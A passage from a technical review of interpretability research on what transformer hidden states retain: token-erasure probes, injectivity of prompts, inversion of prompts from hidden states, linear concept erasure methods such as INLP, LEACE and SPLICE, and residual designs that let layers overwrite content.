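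To test this, they trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each probe takes the stream at one token after one layer and scores every token in the vocabulary. They trained separate probes to predict the current token, each of the three tokens before it, and the next one. The training data was a random sample of 428,000 tokens from The Pile.

Feucht and colleagues then tested the probes on CounterFact, a collection of factual statements such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". They kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama 2 and 5,495 for Llama 3. At the last token of the subject, the probes' accuracy on the current and previous tokens fell sharply in the early layers. They place the drop around layer 10 of 32. On ordinary text, accuracy declined gradually with depth. The sharp drop appeared again at the last tokens of multi-token words from 500 Wikipedia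 articles, with 80,606 test tokens for Llama 2 and 91,935 for Llama 3.

The loss seems to occur where the model completes a unit made of several tokens. The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of the same names. Those tokens should have been just as unfamiliar to the probes, so the drop probably wasn't caused by seeing too few names in training. When the subject was a single token, the probes still recovered the token before it nearly 100 percent of the time.

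Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces the pieces of a word or name with a representation of the whole. If so, a sharp drop in probe accuracy should mark where such units end. They built a score from the drop between layers 1 and 9 and used it to search Wikipedia text for units. In Llama 2 7B, 44.9 percent of the sequences they found were multi-token words or names, but the search found fewer than 2 percent of the multi-token words in the text. In Llama 3 8B, only 5 percent of the sequences were words or names. Others were phrases such as "gold medalists", which may also be units for the model. The drop is therefore a plausible but unreliable sign of word formation.

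### What the failed probes show

Linear erasure requires that no linear predictor beat a constant guess. Feucht and colleagues trained one probe for each layer and position, and a better one might exist. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the probes had an average of 13 training examples per token. For Llama 3, with 128,000 tokens, the average was about three. This shortage alone cannot explain the drop in accuracy, since probes with the same training data succeeded in the first layers, but it limits the kinds of encoding a probe could learn.

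Suppose that by layer 10 the stream at "astern" has one direction for "northeastern" instead of separate directions for "he" and "astern". The word still determines its tokens, because the tokenizer always splits it the same way. But a linear probe would have to learn the tokens of each such word separately, and most of the test words and names probably never occurred in its training data. The probes also learned mainly from tokens inside ordinary text. If the model encodes identity along different directions at the ends of words, a probe trained only on those positions might recover tokens that these probes missed.

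Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed for the whole word instead. In models ranging from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, they trained probes on the stream at the last piece of each word to predict the word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, the accuracy of linear probes started at 80 to 100 percent and declined with depth, but less so in decoder models with more than 5 billion parameters. A small neural network did only slightly better than the linear probe. Word identity therefore seems to last longer than the identity of the pieces, although the comparison is loose because the tasks and vocabularies differ.

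Li and Subramani also gave every word form a random label and trained probes to predict it. These probes did about as well as the real ones, which suggests that the real probes had memorized individual word forms rather than learned any general structure. Memorization matters less for the question of erasure, because a probe can assign the right arbitrary label to a new occurrence of a word only if the stream still reveals which word it is.

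Some attention heads also read information about spelling that is hard to see in the raw stream. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) studied heads in Llama 2 7B that copy exact tokens from earlier in the text. They summed the matrices that 80 of these heads apply to what they read, and multiplied the stream by the result. After this transformation, arithmetic such as "coding" − "code" + "dance" gave a vector nearest to the expected word, here "dancing", more often than in the raw stream. They did not test whether these heads could recover "he" from the stream at "astern".

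Feucht and colleagues measured probe accuracy, not the layers' updates, so none of this shows how the early layers make the pieces harder to read. A later block may cancel the token's embedding, or other content may dilute it until a probe with little training data can no longer detect it.

### Why different prompts almost never collide

Nikolaou and colleagues approached the question from the opposite side. They asked whether two different prompts can ever produce the same stream at the last token of the final layer, which would be information loss in the strict sense. For prompts s and t, let r(s; θ) and r(t; θ) be these two vectors in a model with weights θ. The prompts collide if

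h(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(t; θ)|² = 0

The proof treats h as a function of the weights and has five steps:

1. The function h is analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. This holds because attention, normalization and MLP blocks with smooth activation functions all combine analytic operations. Normalization adds a small constant to the variance, so it never divides by zero.
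2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. On a plane, for example, the zeros might form a curve but could not fill a patch.
3. The function h is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two prompts. If the last tokens differ, it is enough to switch off all the blocks and give those tokens different embeddings. If the prompts first differ earlier, one attention head can copy the differing token to the last position.
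4. Developers start training from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution, which has zero probability of landing on a set without volume. There are finitely many prompts up to the model's maximum length, so the same is true for all pairs together.
5. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but except on a set of measure zero it cannot flatten the region into one without volume. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

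The proof holds even though normalization gives the same output for a vector and its double, because the proof covers only the vectors that actual prompts produce. Normalization would give two of these vectors the same output only if they lay on exactly the same ray or, with LayerNorm, differed only in ways that subtracting the mean and rescaling remove. With random weights, this has probability zero.

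One can still build a model with collisions by hand, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings. Ordinary training also departs from the argument's assumptions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extended the argument to the stream at every layer and to smooth optimizers such as Adam, which are closer to common practice than plain gradient descent. The extension does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, both of which are common.

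Real computers also store numbers with limited precision, so the theorem cannot hold for every prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream at one token has 4,096 entries. At 16 bits each, it can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 needs about 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states. The model accepts prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, so some prompts must produce the same state. Most of these possible prompts would be random strings of tokens, though, and ordinary text is predictable enough to need fewer bits per token.

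### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final-token states of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, The Pile and Python code, which gave about 5 billion pairs per model. They counted a pair as a collision if the two states were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no collisions in any model they tested.

In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every token in the vocabulary to each. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. These pairs differ only in their last token, while pairs in the random sample usually differ in many places. Neither test focuses on prompts that differ in a single earlier token, such as "he" before "astern", though those would be most relevant to the findings of Feucht and colleagues.

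Billions of pairs are also very few compared with all possible prompts. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026), a study of models trained on genetic sequences, likewise found no identical pairs of embeddings in its sample. It cautions that such a finite check doesn't prove that all inputs have different embeddings or show that anyone could recover the inputs.

### Recovering a prompt token by token

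Nikolaou and colleagues also developed an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the model's internal states. Suppose a model's vocabulary is "a", "b" and "c", and someone has the states for the prompt "a b" but not the prompt itself. The state at the first position depends only on the first token. Running the model on each of the three tokens gives three candidate states, and only the state for "a" matches.

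The state at the second position depends on both tokens, and the first must be "a". Running the model on "a a", "a b" and "a c" gives three more candidate states, and only the one for "a b" matches. The whole search takes at most six attempts. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000, the search takes at most about a million attempts, compared with 50,000²⁰ possible prompts. SIPIT usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

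SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts from the states of GPT-2 Small. Each prompt was 20 tokens long, and 90 were meaningful sentences while 10 were random tokens. SIPIT took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with more than an hour when it tried tokens in random order. It also recovered all of the 10-token prompts in a test with Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, after trying about 0.2 percent of the vocabulary for each token.

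SIPIT needs the state at every position. To recover "northeastern", it would get "he" from the state at "he" and then use the state at "astern" to find only "astern". Success would show that a state still depends on its own token, even where a linear probe can no longer identify that token, but not that the state at "astern" alone reveals "he". The theorem and the collision tests are the relevant evidence for that, since they concern a single state.

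Recovery also depends on the search method. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried a different search on GPT-2. It adjusts an artificial embedding until the model's output matches the known state, then looks for the nearest real tokens. With 2,000 candidate tokens, it recovered 66.9 percent of 10-token prompts exactly. With 10,000 candidates and twice as many adjustment steps, it recovered 97.5 percent. Most failures involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts in a test on the same kind of prompt, so the lower scores reflect the search rather than missing information.

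Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the information is still present. This is correct in the idealized model with unlimited precision. Under that assumption, token erasure in the Llama models means only that the information has become harder for probes to read, not that it is lost. The theorem does not address how much harder it becomes.

### How far apart the states are

The theorem guarantees that the distance between two states is above zero but sets no minimum. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, proved that some distances become arbitrarily small. They compared a sequence with a copy that has its last token repeated once. If the effect of position fades with distance, the two final states get closer as the sequence grows.

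A simple average shows why. A head that attends equally to n tokens gives each a weight of 1/n, so one extra token changes the result less as n grows. This is consistent with Nikolaou and colleagues, because 1/n is above zero for every n. But once the difference between the two states is smaller than the rounding step of the computer's arithmetic, they can become identical.

Barbero and colleagues also gave Gemini 1.5 a string of ones followed by a zero and asked for the last digit. It began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. A hint that the answer might not be one greatly improved its performance, so the zero was still available to the model in at least some of these cases.

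Ordinary prompts are further apart. The table gives the smallest distance that Nikolaou and colleagues found among their 100,000 prompts.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |

The distances grow a great deal with depth, but this may only reflect the stream's growing norm, which normalization removes before the next block. The larger distances therefore may not mean that later layers separate prompts more clearly.

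Von Strauss measured both kinds of distance in Llama 3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. He found the distance from each of up to 100,000 prompts to its nearest neighbor, then took the 1st percentile of these distances. This value grew with depth, largely because the norm did. When he divided it by the layer's average norm, it stayed roughly level. So for a block that reads a normalized stream, the closest prompts are about as easy to tell apart in later layers as in earlier ones. In a small GPT-2 that he trained from scratch, the normalized distance also showed no trend over training.

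Von Strauss divided the distance between two prompts' states by the number of tokens in which the prompts differ. For the pairs with the smallest ratios, the ratio shrank as prompts got longer. Changing a single word thus tends to change the state less in a long prompt, which agrees with the direction of Barbero's result.

### Rounding the states and rounding the weights

The smallest distance between states determines how much rounding they can tolerate. If the two closest states are 0.6 apart, each can move by just under 0.3 in any direction without meeting the other. Von Strauss proved that half the smallest distance is the exact limit. Larger errors do not always cause collisions, but some would.

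He tested this by rounding stored states to a small number of evenly spaced values, with the spacing set by the largest entry in each layer. Li and Subramani found that the largest activations in Llama 3 8B are around 30 to 40 in their data. If the largest is 30, the values are about 0.24 apart at 8 bits and about 4 apart at 4 bits. At 4 bits, every entry between −2 and 2 becomes zero, and any difference between prompts that lies only in those entries is lost.

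In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, von Strauss found no collisions at 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts had identical rounded states, mostly in the deeper layers, so the rounding did destroy information. His method makes collisions more likely than necessary because a few large entries set the step size for all the others. He also rounded copies of the states after the model had run, so the result does not show what would happen if the model itself computed with 4-bit activations.

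Rounding the weights had no such effect. Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4-mini at 4 and 8 bits and found no collisions. The smallest distances between prompts in the final layer were 1.5 to 5.2 times as large as at full precision. The residual stream vectors may have become longer, though, so the larger distances don't show that prompts are easier to tell apart.

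The contrast arises because rounding the weights produces a slightly different model that still computes its states with fine precision, while rounding the states directly replaces many possible vectors with one. The theorem applies in neither case, since rounded weights no longer come from a continuous distribution.

### Reading a whole prompt from one state

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) tested whether a trained network can recover a prompt from the final state of its last token alone. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the network recovered 35 percent of the tokens in 16-token texts, but only 5 percent in 512-token texts. The results for Qwen 3 0.6B were almost the same.

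A weak reader cannot fully explain the low scores. Badger also trained small transformers to store their input in one vector, and the same kind of reader recovered 95 percent of 256 tokens from such a model and between a third and a half of 512 tokens. From a small model trained to predict the next token, it recovered 5.0 percent of 512 tokens, barely more than the 4.7 percent from an untrained model. Badger argues that next-token prediction does little to train a model to keep its whole input readable, since each prediction usually depends on only a few earlier tokens.

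This is again a failure of particular methods of reading the states, so it does not refute the theorem. Badger accepts that practically any current model gives each text in a finite collection a different state. He calls a model invertible in practice only if someone can find a way to recover the input with a reasonable amount of compute, and he allowed about 24 hours on one H100 processor. By that standard, most of a long text's tokens cannot be recovered from its last state, although the text is easy to recover from the states at all positions together.

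### Whether the differences affect predictions

A difference between two states might also have no practical effect on the model's predictions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem from internal states to next-token probabilities. With unlimited precision, two different prompts almost surely give different probabilities too. Every token affects the output in this narrow sense, but the extension sets no minimum size for this effect either, so it could be far too small to change any word the model writes.

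*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) compares the directions in which prompts differ with those that matter for prediction. Bell used gradients to find the 128 directions in a middle layer where small changes most affect the next-token prediction. Across ten models, these directions contained roughly as much of the distance between neighbouring prompts as 128 random directions would, which is about 18 percent for a 4,096-dimensional stream. Most of the difference between prompts therefore lies in directions where a small change has less effect on the next token.

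The rest of the stream is still useful. When Bell deleted the 128 most sensitive directions in Mistral 7B, the predicted probabilities changed by only 0.06 nats (a unit for how far two distributions diverge). In the modern models he highlights, keeping only the 128 most sensitive directions changed the predictions by 5 to 10 nats. In GPT-2 models, deleting the sensitive directions did more damage than keeping only them. Sensitivity to small changes is a poor guide to what a model relies on. The measurements also cover only the next token, while later tokens can read the same state through attention.

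Bell's experiments with noise suggest that the differences between prompts are larger than the theorem requires. He added random noise to the states in 1,536 ways and had an attacker who knew the type of noise try to pick out the original prompt from a large set. No setting gave moderate protection against the attacker while keeping the predictions even moderately accurate. In a separate test, a trained network recovered 94 percent of GPT-2 prompts exactly from a full sequence of noise-free states. One type of noise reduced this to zero, but it also failed to combine moderate protection with moderately accurate predictions.

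## Removing a concept from outside with linear erasure

A concept is linearly erased when no linear predictor of it beats a constant guess. The failed probes for token identity could not establish this, but researchers can impose it by editing a model's internal states with a formula. Developers might use this to keep a hiring model from relying on gender, and researchers use it to test whether a model depends on a property such as part of speech. The guarantee covers only linear predictors applied to the edited states, so the concept can survive in another form and become linearly readable again in a later layer.

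### Repeated projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the states.
2. Remove from every state the component that the classifier reads.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited states, and repeat until no classifier beats always guessing the most common class.

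Before erasure, a linear classifier perfectly separated the embeddings of words associated with men from those of words associated with women. After 35 rounds of erasure, its accuracy was 49.3 percent. A small neural network still reached 85.0 percent, so the embeddings retained gender information in a form that linear classifiers cannot use.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to study BERT, an early language model. The method tests whether a model uses a property by removing it and measuring how much the predictions change. In BERT's final states, a linear probe identified a word's part of speech with 92.3 percent accuracy and the starts of phrases with 85.1 percent. Removing part of speech lowered BERT's own accuracy at naming the words in its input from 94.1 to 61.9 percent. Removing phrase starts had almost no effect (94.0 percent before, 94.2 after),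 so BERT encoded them at that depth but did not use them.

Two controls support the result for part of speech. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy only to 89.7 percent. When Elazar and colleagues restored the part-of-speech labels and retrained the output step, accuracy rose to 97.3 percent, so the missing labels could account for the drop in accuracy. But INLP is imprecise. It removed 264 of BERT's 768 dimensions for part of speech and 738 for grammatical relations. Removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy to just 12.3 percent.

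Much of this damage is avoidable. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed only the direction between the two groups' average states. One such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less.

### The condition for linear erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear predictors of a concept do no better than a constant if and only if the states have the same mean in every category of the concept. Equivalently, the cross-covariance of state and concept is zero. For a yes-or-no concept, the cross-covariance is a vector with one entry per coordinate of the state. An entry is positive if its coordinate tends to be higher when the concept is present. The theorem applies to convex measures of error, such as squared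 and logarithmic error, but not to accuracy.

One half of the proof shows that if all categories have the same mean, no linear predictor does better than the best constant. A linear predictor's average output over a category equals its output at the category's mean, and with a convex error measure, replacing the predictions within each category by their average never increases the total error. When the means are equal, this replacement gives the same prediction everywhere. The other half shows that if some coordinate covaries with the concept, adding a small multiple of that coordinate, with the right sign, to the best constant guess lowers the squared error.

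Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), sets the cross-covariance to zero while changing the states as little as possible on average. For a single yes-or-no or numerical concept, the formula is

r(x) = x − s (s′C⁻¹(x − m)) / (s′C⁻¹s)

where x is the state, m is the mean of the states, C is their covariance matrix, s is their cross-covariance with the concept, and ′ marks the transpose. The term s′C⁻¹(x − m) is the best linear estimate of how far the concept lies above or below its average, given x. The formula converts this estimate into a step along s and subtracts it. The cross-covariance of the result is s − s(s′C⁻¹s)/(s′C⁻¹s), which is zero.

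Take m = 0, C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and s = (1, 0). Each coordinate has a variance of 2, the two have a covariance of 1, and only the first covaries with the concept. Then s′C⁻¹ is (2/3, −1/3) and s′C⁻¹s is 2/3, so

r(x) = (x₁ − (x₁ − x₂/2), x₂) = (x₂/2, x₂)

The state (3, 2) becomes (1, 2). LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second coordinate, which does not covary with the concept. Setting the first coordinate to zero would also erase the concept, but the mean squared change would be 2 instead of 1.5.

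INLP would do worse here. A least-squares classifier predicts the concept from the states' component along (2, −1). Removing that component leaves only the one along (1, 2), which still covaries with the concept. INLP therefore needs a second round, which removes that component too and leaves nothing.

LEACE maps some different vectors to the same result. For example, (3, 2) and (5, 2) both become (1, 2). This loses information in the strict sense, but it would make two prompts identical only if their states differed exactly along s. The concept itself may still be recoverable.

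### Erasing part of speech at every layer

Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT, editing one layer at a time. To erase the distinctions among 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, but a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common class. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses part of speech. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. The damage at layer 6 probably came from the other content that INLP removed.

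Because LEACE changes so little, researchers can apply it at every layer of a model, a procedure Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They run many labelled texts up to the first layer, compute an eraser from the resulting hidden states, and apply it. They then run the edited states through that layer, compute the next eraser from its output, and repeat this for each remaining layer.

The erasers have to be fitted in this order because each edit changes the states that later layers produce. Suppose the concept covaries with a later layer's states along (1, 0) in the unedited model, as in the example above, but along (1, 1) after the earlier edits. An eraser fitted to the unedited model would turn this new cross-covariance into (0.5, 1) instead of zero, so a linear predictor could still detect the concept.

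In the main experiment, Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from seven LLaMA and Pythia models, using labels from a standard language tool. They fitted the erasers on about 4 million tokens and measured prediction error on another 4 million. As a control, they removed as many random directions as LEACE removed. They also tried SAL, an older eraser that gives the same linear guarantee but ignores correlations between coordinates. The table gives the error in bits per byte of text for four of the models. The last row is the error of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

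| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Token frequency only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, which suggests that these models rely on it heavily. The gap between LEACE and SAL shows how much the estimate of this reliance depends on the eraser. Belrose and colleagues point out that they would have overestimated the importance of part of speech if they had used only SAL.

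LEACE may still overestimate how much a model relies on part of speech. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than token frequencies alone would, although a model that lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use those frequencies. The control, which erases random directions, does not settle this because those directions are unlikely to contain much of the information that correlates with part of speech. Part of speech is also a very broad concept, and Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower ones.

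### What a pre-norm block could do

An eraser applied directly to the residual stream acts on the stream at its actual magnitude. A pre-norm block receives the stream only after normalization has removed that magnitude, and Heimersheim and Turner argued that this makes it hard for the block to subtract the right amount at every token.

However, linear erasure demands less than exact subtraction at every token, because it depends only on averages. Suppose that an attention head attends only to the current token, computes a weighted sum g of its normalized input, and writes −k·g·s, where k is a fixed number. The cross-covariance of the stream and the concept then changes from s to

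s − k · Cov(g, concept) · s

This is zero when k = 1/Cov(g, concept). The head would still subtract the wrong amount at many tokens, but the category means would be equal. Normalization therefore makes it harder to cancel an update token by token, but a head can still erase a concept linearly if g covaries with the concept. The right value of k and a LEACE eraser both depend on the mix of texts. But LEACE is fitted to labelled examples, while a block would learn k only if doing so improved the model's predictions.

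The hidden size was not an issue in the part-of-speech experiment, because Belrose and colleagues edited each input immediately after normalization. In a pre-norm model, this changes only the copy that a block reads. The scrubbing therefore stops the blocks from using the concept, or at least its linearly readable part, without erasing anything from the residual stream.

### What equal means leave behind

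Two categories can have the same mean and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose one category varies along the direction (1, 1), the other varies along (1, −1), and both average zero. No linear predictor does better than a constant one, but |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| is positive for the first category and negative for the second. Four ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, can compute this difference, and a linear predictor can then separate the categories perfectly.

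Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found this pattern in DINOv2, an image model. They trained it to tell landbirds from waterbirds on pictures in which every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water. They applied LEACE at layer 9 during training to stop the model from relying on the background. A new linear probe for the background then scored 0.59 at layer 9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again. LEACE had made the average states for land and water equal, but the land and water states still varied in different directions around that average.

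All of DINOv2's weights could change in this experiment, so the model could adapt to the eraser. According to Fel and colleagues, every layer of ReLU neurons carries some of this nonlinear code, and training strengthens it when the eraser is refitted as the model changes. A model with fixed weights, like those in the part-of-speech experiment, may carry less of it. The nonlinear probe also failed when the team applied the erasers at the last layer instead. They interpret this as real erasure because the probe was more powerful than the part of the model that reads the last layer. A stronger probe might still detect the concept there.

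Equal means over a whole dataset also don't guarantee equal means within its parts. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender can be unreadable across a whole collection of biographies but still readable among those of nurses. This may explain a result from Belrose and colleagues, who erased gender from BERT's final states for biographies labelled by profession. The gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the edited states, the gap rose to 0.158.

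Some methods also aim to remove nonlinear information. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network to detect the concept, then uses the network's gradients to move each state to a point where the network cannot classify it. As with INLP, the result protects against the type of predictor used to build it. Belrose and colleagues note that nonlinear erasers designed for one family of functions have worked poorly against others. They conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear predictor without ruining the states, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a state could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to find it without the key.

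### Concepts that return in later layers

Elazar and colleagues ran the earliest test of whether a model restores an erased property. They used INLP to remove part of speech from one layer of BERT, then trained new probes on all later layers. The later probes were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual when the removal was at one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points less accurate when it was at a higher layer. BERT is a post-norm model, so pre-norm models are not the only ones in which erased properties return.

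The pattern reversed for masked words, which BERT has to infer from the surrounding text. After removal from layer 2, no probe on a later layer exceeded 42.1 percent accuracy, compared with 31.8 percent for always guessing the most common class. Elazar and colleagues don't explain the difference. It may arise because any layer that can identify a visible word can still recover its part of speech, whereas at a masked position this information has to be built up from context. They also found that some properties became easier to read after a removal, which they attribute to correlated features.

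In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE directly to the residual stream of AION-1, a 12-layer transformer that processes images and brightness measurements of galaxies. They erased spatial extent, a measure of how spread out a galaxy looks, after the first layer. The table shows how well linear probes could then predict spatial extent, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting a constant. In the control, they fitted the eraser to randomly shuffled labels.

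| Point in the model | No edit | Spatial extent erased | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1, where the edit takes place | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.902 |
| After the attention block of layer 2 | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.912 |
| End of the model | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.932 |

A single attention block therefore restored almost all of the linear readability. Zhang and colleagues do not establish how, but the individual tokens may still have contained the information. They fitted and tested the eraser on the average over a galaxy's 585 tokens, so the guarantee covers only that average. Suppose two tokens have the values +2 and −2 along some direction in extended galaxies, and −2 and +2 in compact ones, so that the average is zero for both kinds. An attention head that weights the first token by three quarters and the second by one quarter produces +1 for extended galaxies and −1 for compact ones,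 which a linear probe can read. The block could also have recovered the information from a nonlinear code like the one in DINOv2.

Although the concept came back, the erasure did some lasting harm to the model's main task. At the end of the model, a linear probe for the galaxy's redshift (a proxy for its distance) scored 0.865 after the erasure, compared with 0.918 without an edit and 0.908 in the control.

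Similarly, if a researcher erases a concept at one token in a language model, attention heads in later layers can copy it back from other tokens that carry it. Concept scrubbing edits the input at every token and layer, so it prevents this recovery from linearly readable copies but not from nonlinear ones. Belrose and colleagues left open whether a model trained under such constraints would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. The DINOv2 result suggests that a model can, although the eraser there acted at only one layer.

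### Damage to correlated content

If most of the professors in a dataset are men, erasing gender also removes some of what identifies professors. LEACE makes the smallest possible change to the states, but even that can remove information a task needs. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE (also known as SPLINCE), which sets the states' cross-covariance with the unwanted concept to zero while keeping their cross-covariance with a chosen task label exactly the same.

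Suppose the task label in the two-dimensional example has a cross-covariance of (1, 1) with the state. LEACE changes this cross-covariance to (0.5, 1). SPLICE instead uses r(x) = (x₂, x₂), which keeps it at (1, 1) and still has no covariance with the concept. The mean squared change to the state is 2 with SPLICE, compared with 1.5 with LEACE. If the cross-covariances of the concept and the task with the state lie along the same direction, no linear edit can remove the first and preserve the second.

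The extra condition matters when the weights that read the edited states stay fixed, as they usually do in a language model. It may make no difference when a new linear classifier is trained on the edited states. In the example, both edited states depend only on x₂, so the classifier would make the same predictions from either. Holstege and colleagues prove that the predictions match for any two linear erasers that remove the same directions, as long as the classifier is trained without a penalty on large weights.

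They tested this case by editing the final states of Llama models on prompts about professions, such as "the plumber wanted that". Some professions suggest a gender by stereotype, like "plumber", and others by definition, like "waitress". They aimed to erase the stereotype and keep the definition. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a profession's stereotype or definition score rises by one unit toward male. A factor of 1 means no effect.

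| Edit | Llama 2 7B: stereotype | Llama 2 7B: definition | Llama 3 8B: stereotype | Llama 3 8B: definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three erasers removed the effect of stereotypes and slightly reversed it. SPLICE kept more of the effect of definitions than LEACE did, but in Llama 2 7B it raised that effect well above its original level, so preserving a covariance does not always preserve behavior. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers, where the covariance with a label may not match the directions that later blocks use.

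Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, reduce the overlap before erasing the unwanted concept. To measure how much erasing one concept damages another, they apply LEACE to the first and calculate the fraction by which a probe's score for the second falls. A drop from 0.5 to 0.4, for example, is an interference of 0.2. They then train a transformation of the states that reduces the interference between the unwanted concept and the task, and run existing erasers on the result. Across their datasets and erasers, this raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 21.89 percentage points on average. The unwanted concept remained about as detectable as it was with the erasers alone, so the improvement did not come from erasing less.

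## Residual connections redesigned so that layers can erase

Researchers can also train models from scratch with a design that lets blocks erase. If pre-norm models predict text less well because their blocks cannot easily delete old content, a model whose blocks can delete it should reach a lower loss. *Deep Delta Learning*, which first appeared in January 2026, comes closest to testing this. Other recent designs, which reduce dilution or let a block choose among earlier updates, also lower the loss. They are a useful comparison because a new design usually changes several things at once, including how much a model can store and how easily it trains.

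### A block that overwrites one direction

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Delta Learning*, replaced the plain addition after each block with

x(new) = x + b k (v − k′x)

Here x is the residual stream at one token, and k is a unit vector in the direction of the block's ordinary output. The dot product k′x is the amount the stream already contains along k. Two small added components compute v, the amount it should contain, and b, a gate between 0 and 2 that determines how much of the difference between v and k′x to apply. The part of x at right angles to k does not change.

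Suppose the stream is 3f + 4g, where f and g are perpendicular vectors of length one, and the block chooses k = f and v = 1. The difference v − k′x is then −2.

- With b = 0, the block adds nothing and the stream is still 3f + 4g.
- With b = 0.5, it adds −f, which leaves 2f + 4g.
- With b = 1, it adds −2f, which leaves f + 4g, so the new amount has replaced the old one.
- With b = 1.5, it adds −3f and overshoots the target, which leaves 4g.

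To delete f rather than replace it, the block needs b = 1 and v = 0. In the models that Zhang and colleagues trained, v lies between 0 and 4, so it can come very close to zero.

The rule computes the amount to erase, k′x, from the unnormalized stream, though the block still reads a normalized copy to choose k, and so does the gate. If the stream were 6f + 8g, with the same k and v and b = 1, the rule would add −5f and again leave one unit of f. The rule therefore uses the stream's size, which normalization removes from an ordinary block's input, as Heimersheim and Turner pointed out.

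Each block overwrites only one direction per token, so a second copy of the feature along another direction survives. Zhang and colleagues also show that for fixed k, v and b, the old stream can be recomputed from the new one unless b is exactly 1. At b = 1, information is lost because two streams that differ only along k become identical. In practice, different streams will usually produce slightly different k, v and b, so the results will differ too.

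The rule also forces a block to erase along the same direction it writes. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) drops this restriction for a fixed-size memory that the model updates from token to token instead of from layer to layer. The model learned nearly perpendicular directions for erasing and writing, and it did better than a comparable model that used one direction for both.

### The loss with and without the erase term

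Zhang and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters (12 layers) and 354 million (24 layers), each on 49 billion tokens of web text. They also tried a stream with four channels, which stores four numbers for each dimension instead of one. A learned compressor combines the channels into a vector of normal width as input to each block, and the update rewrites all four channels along k.

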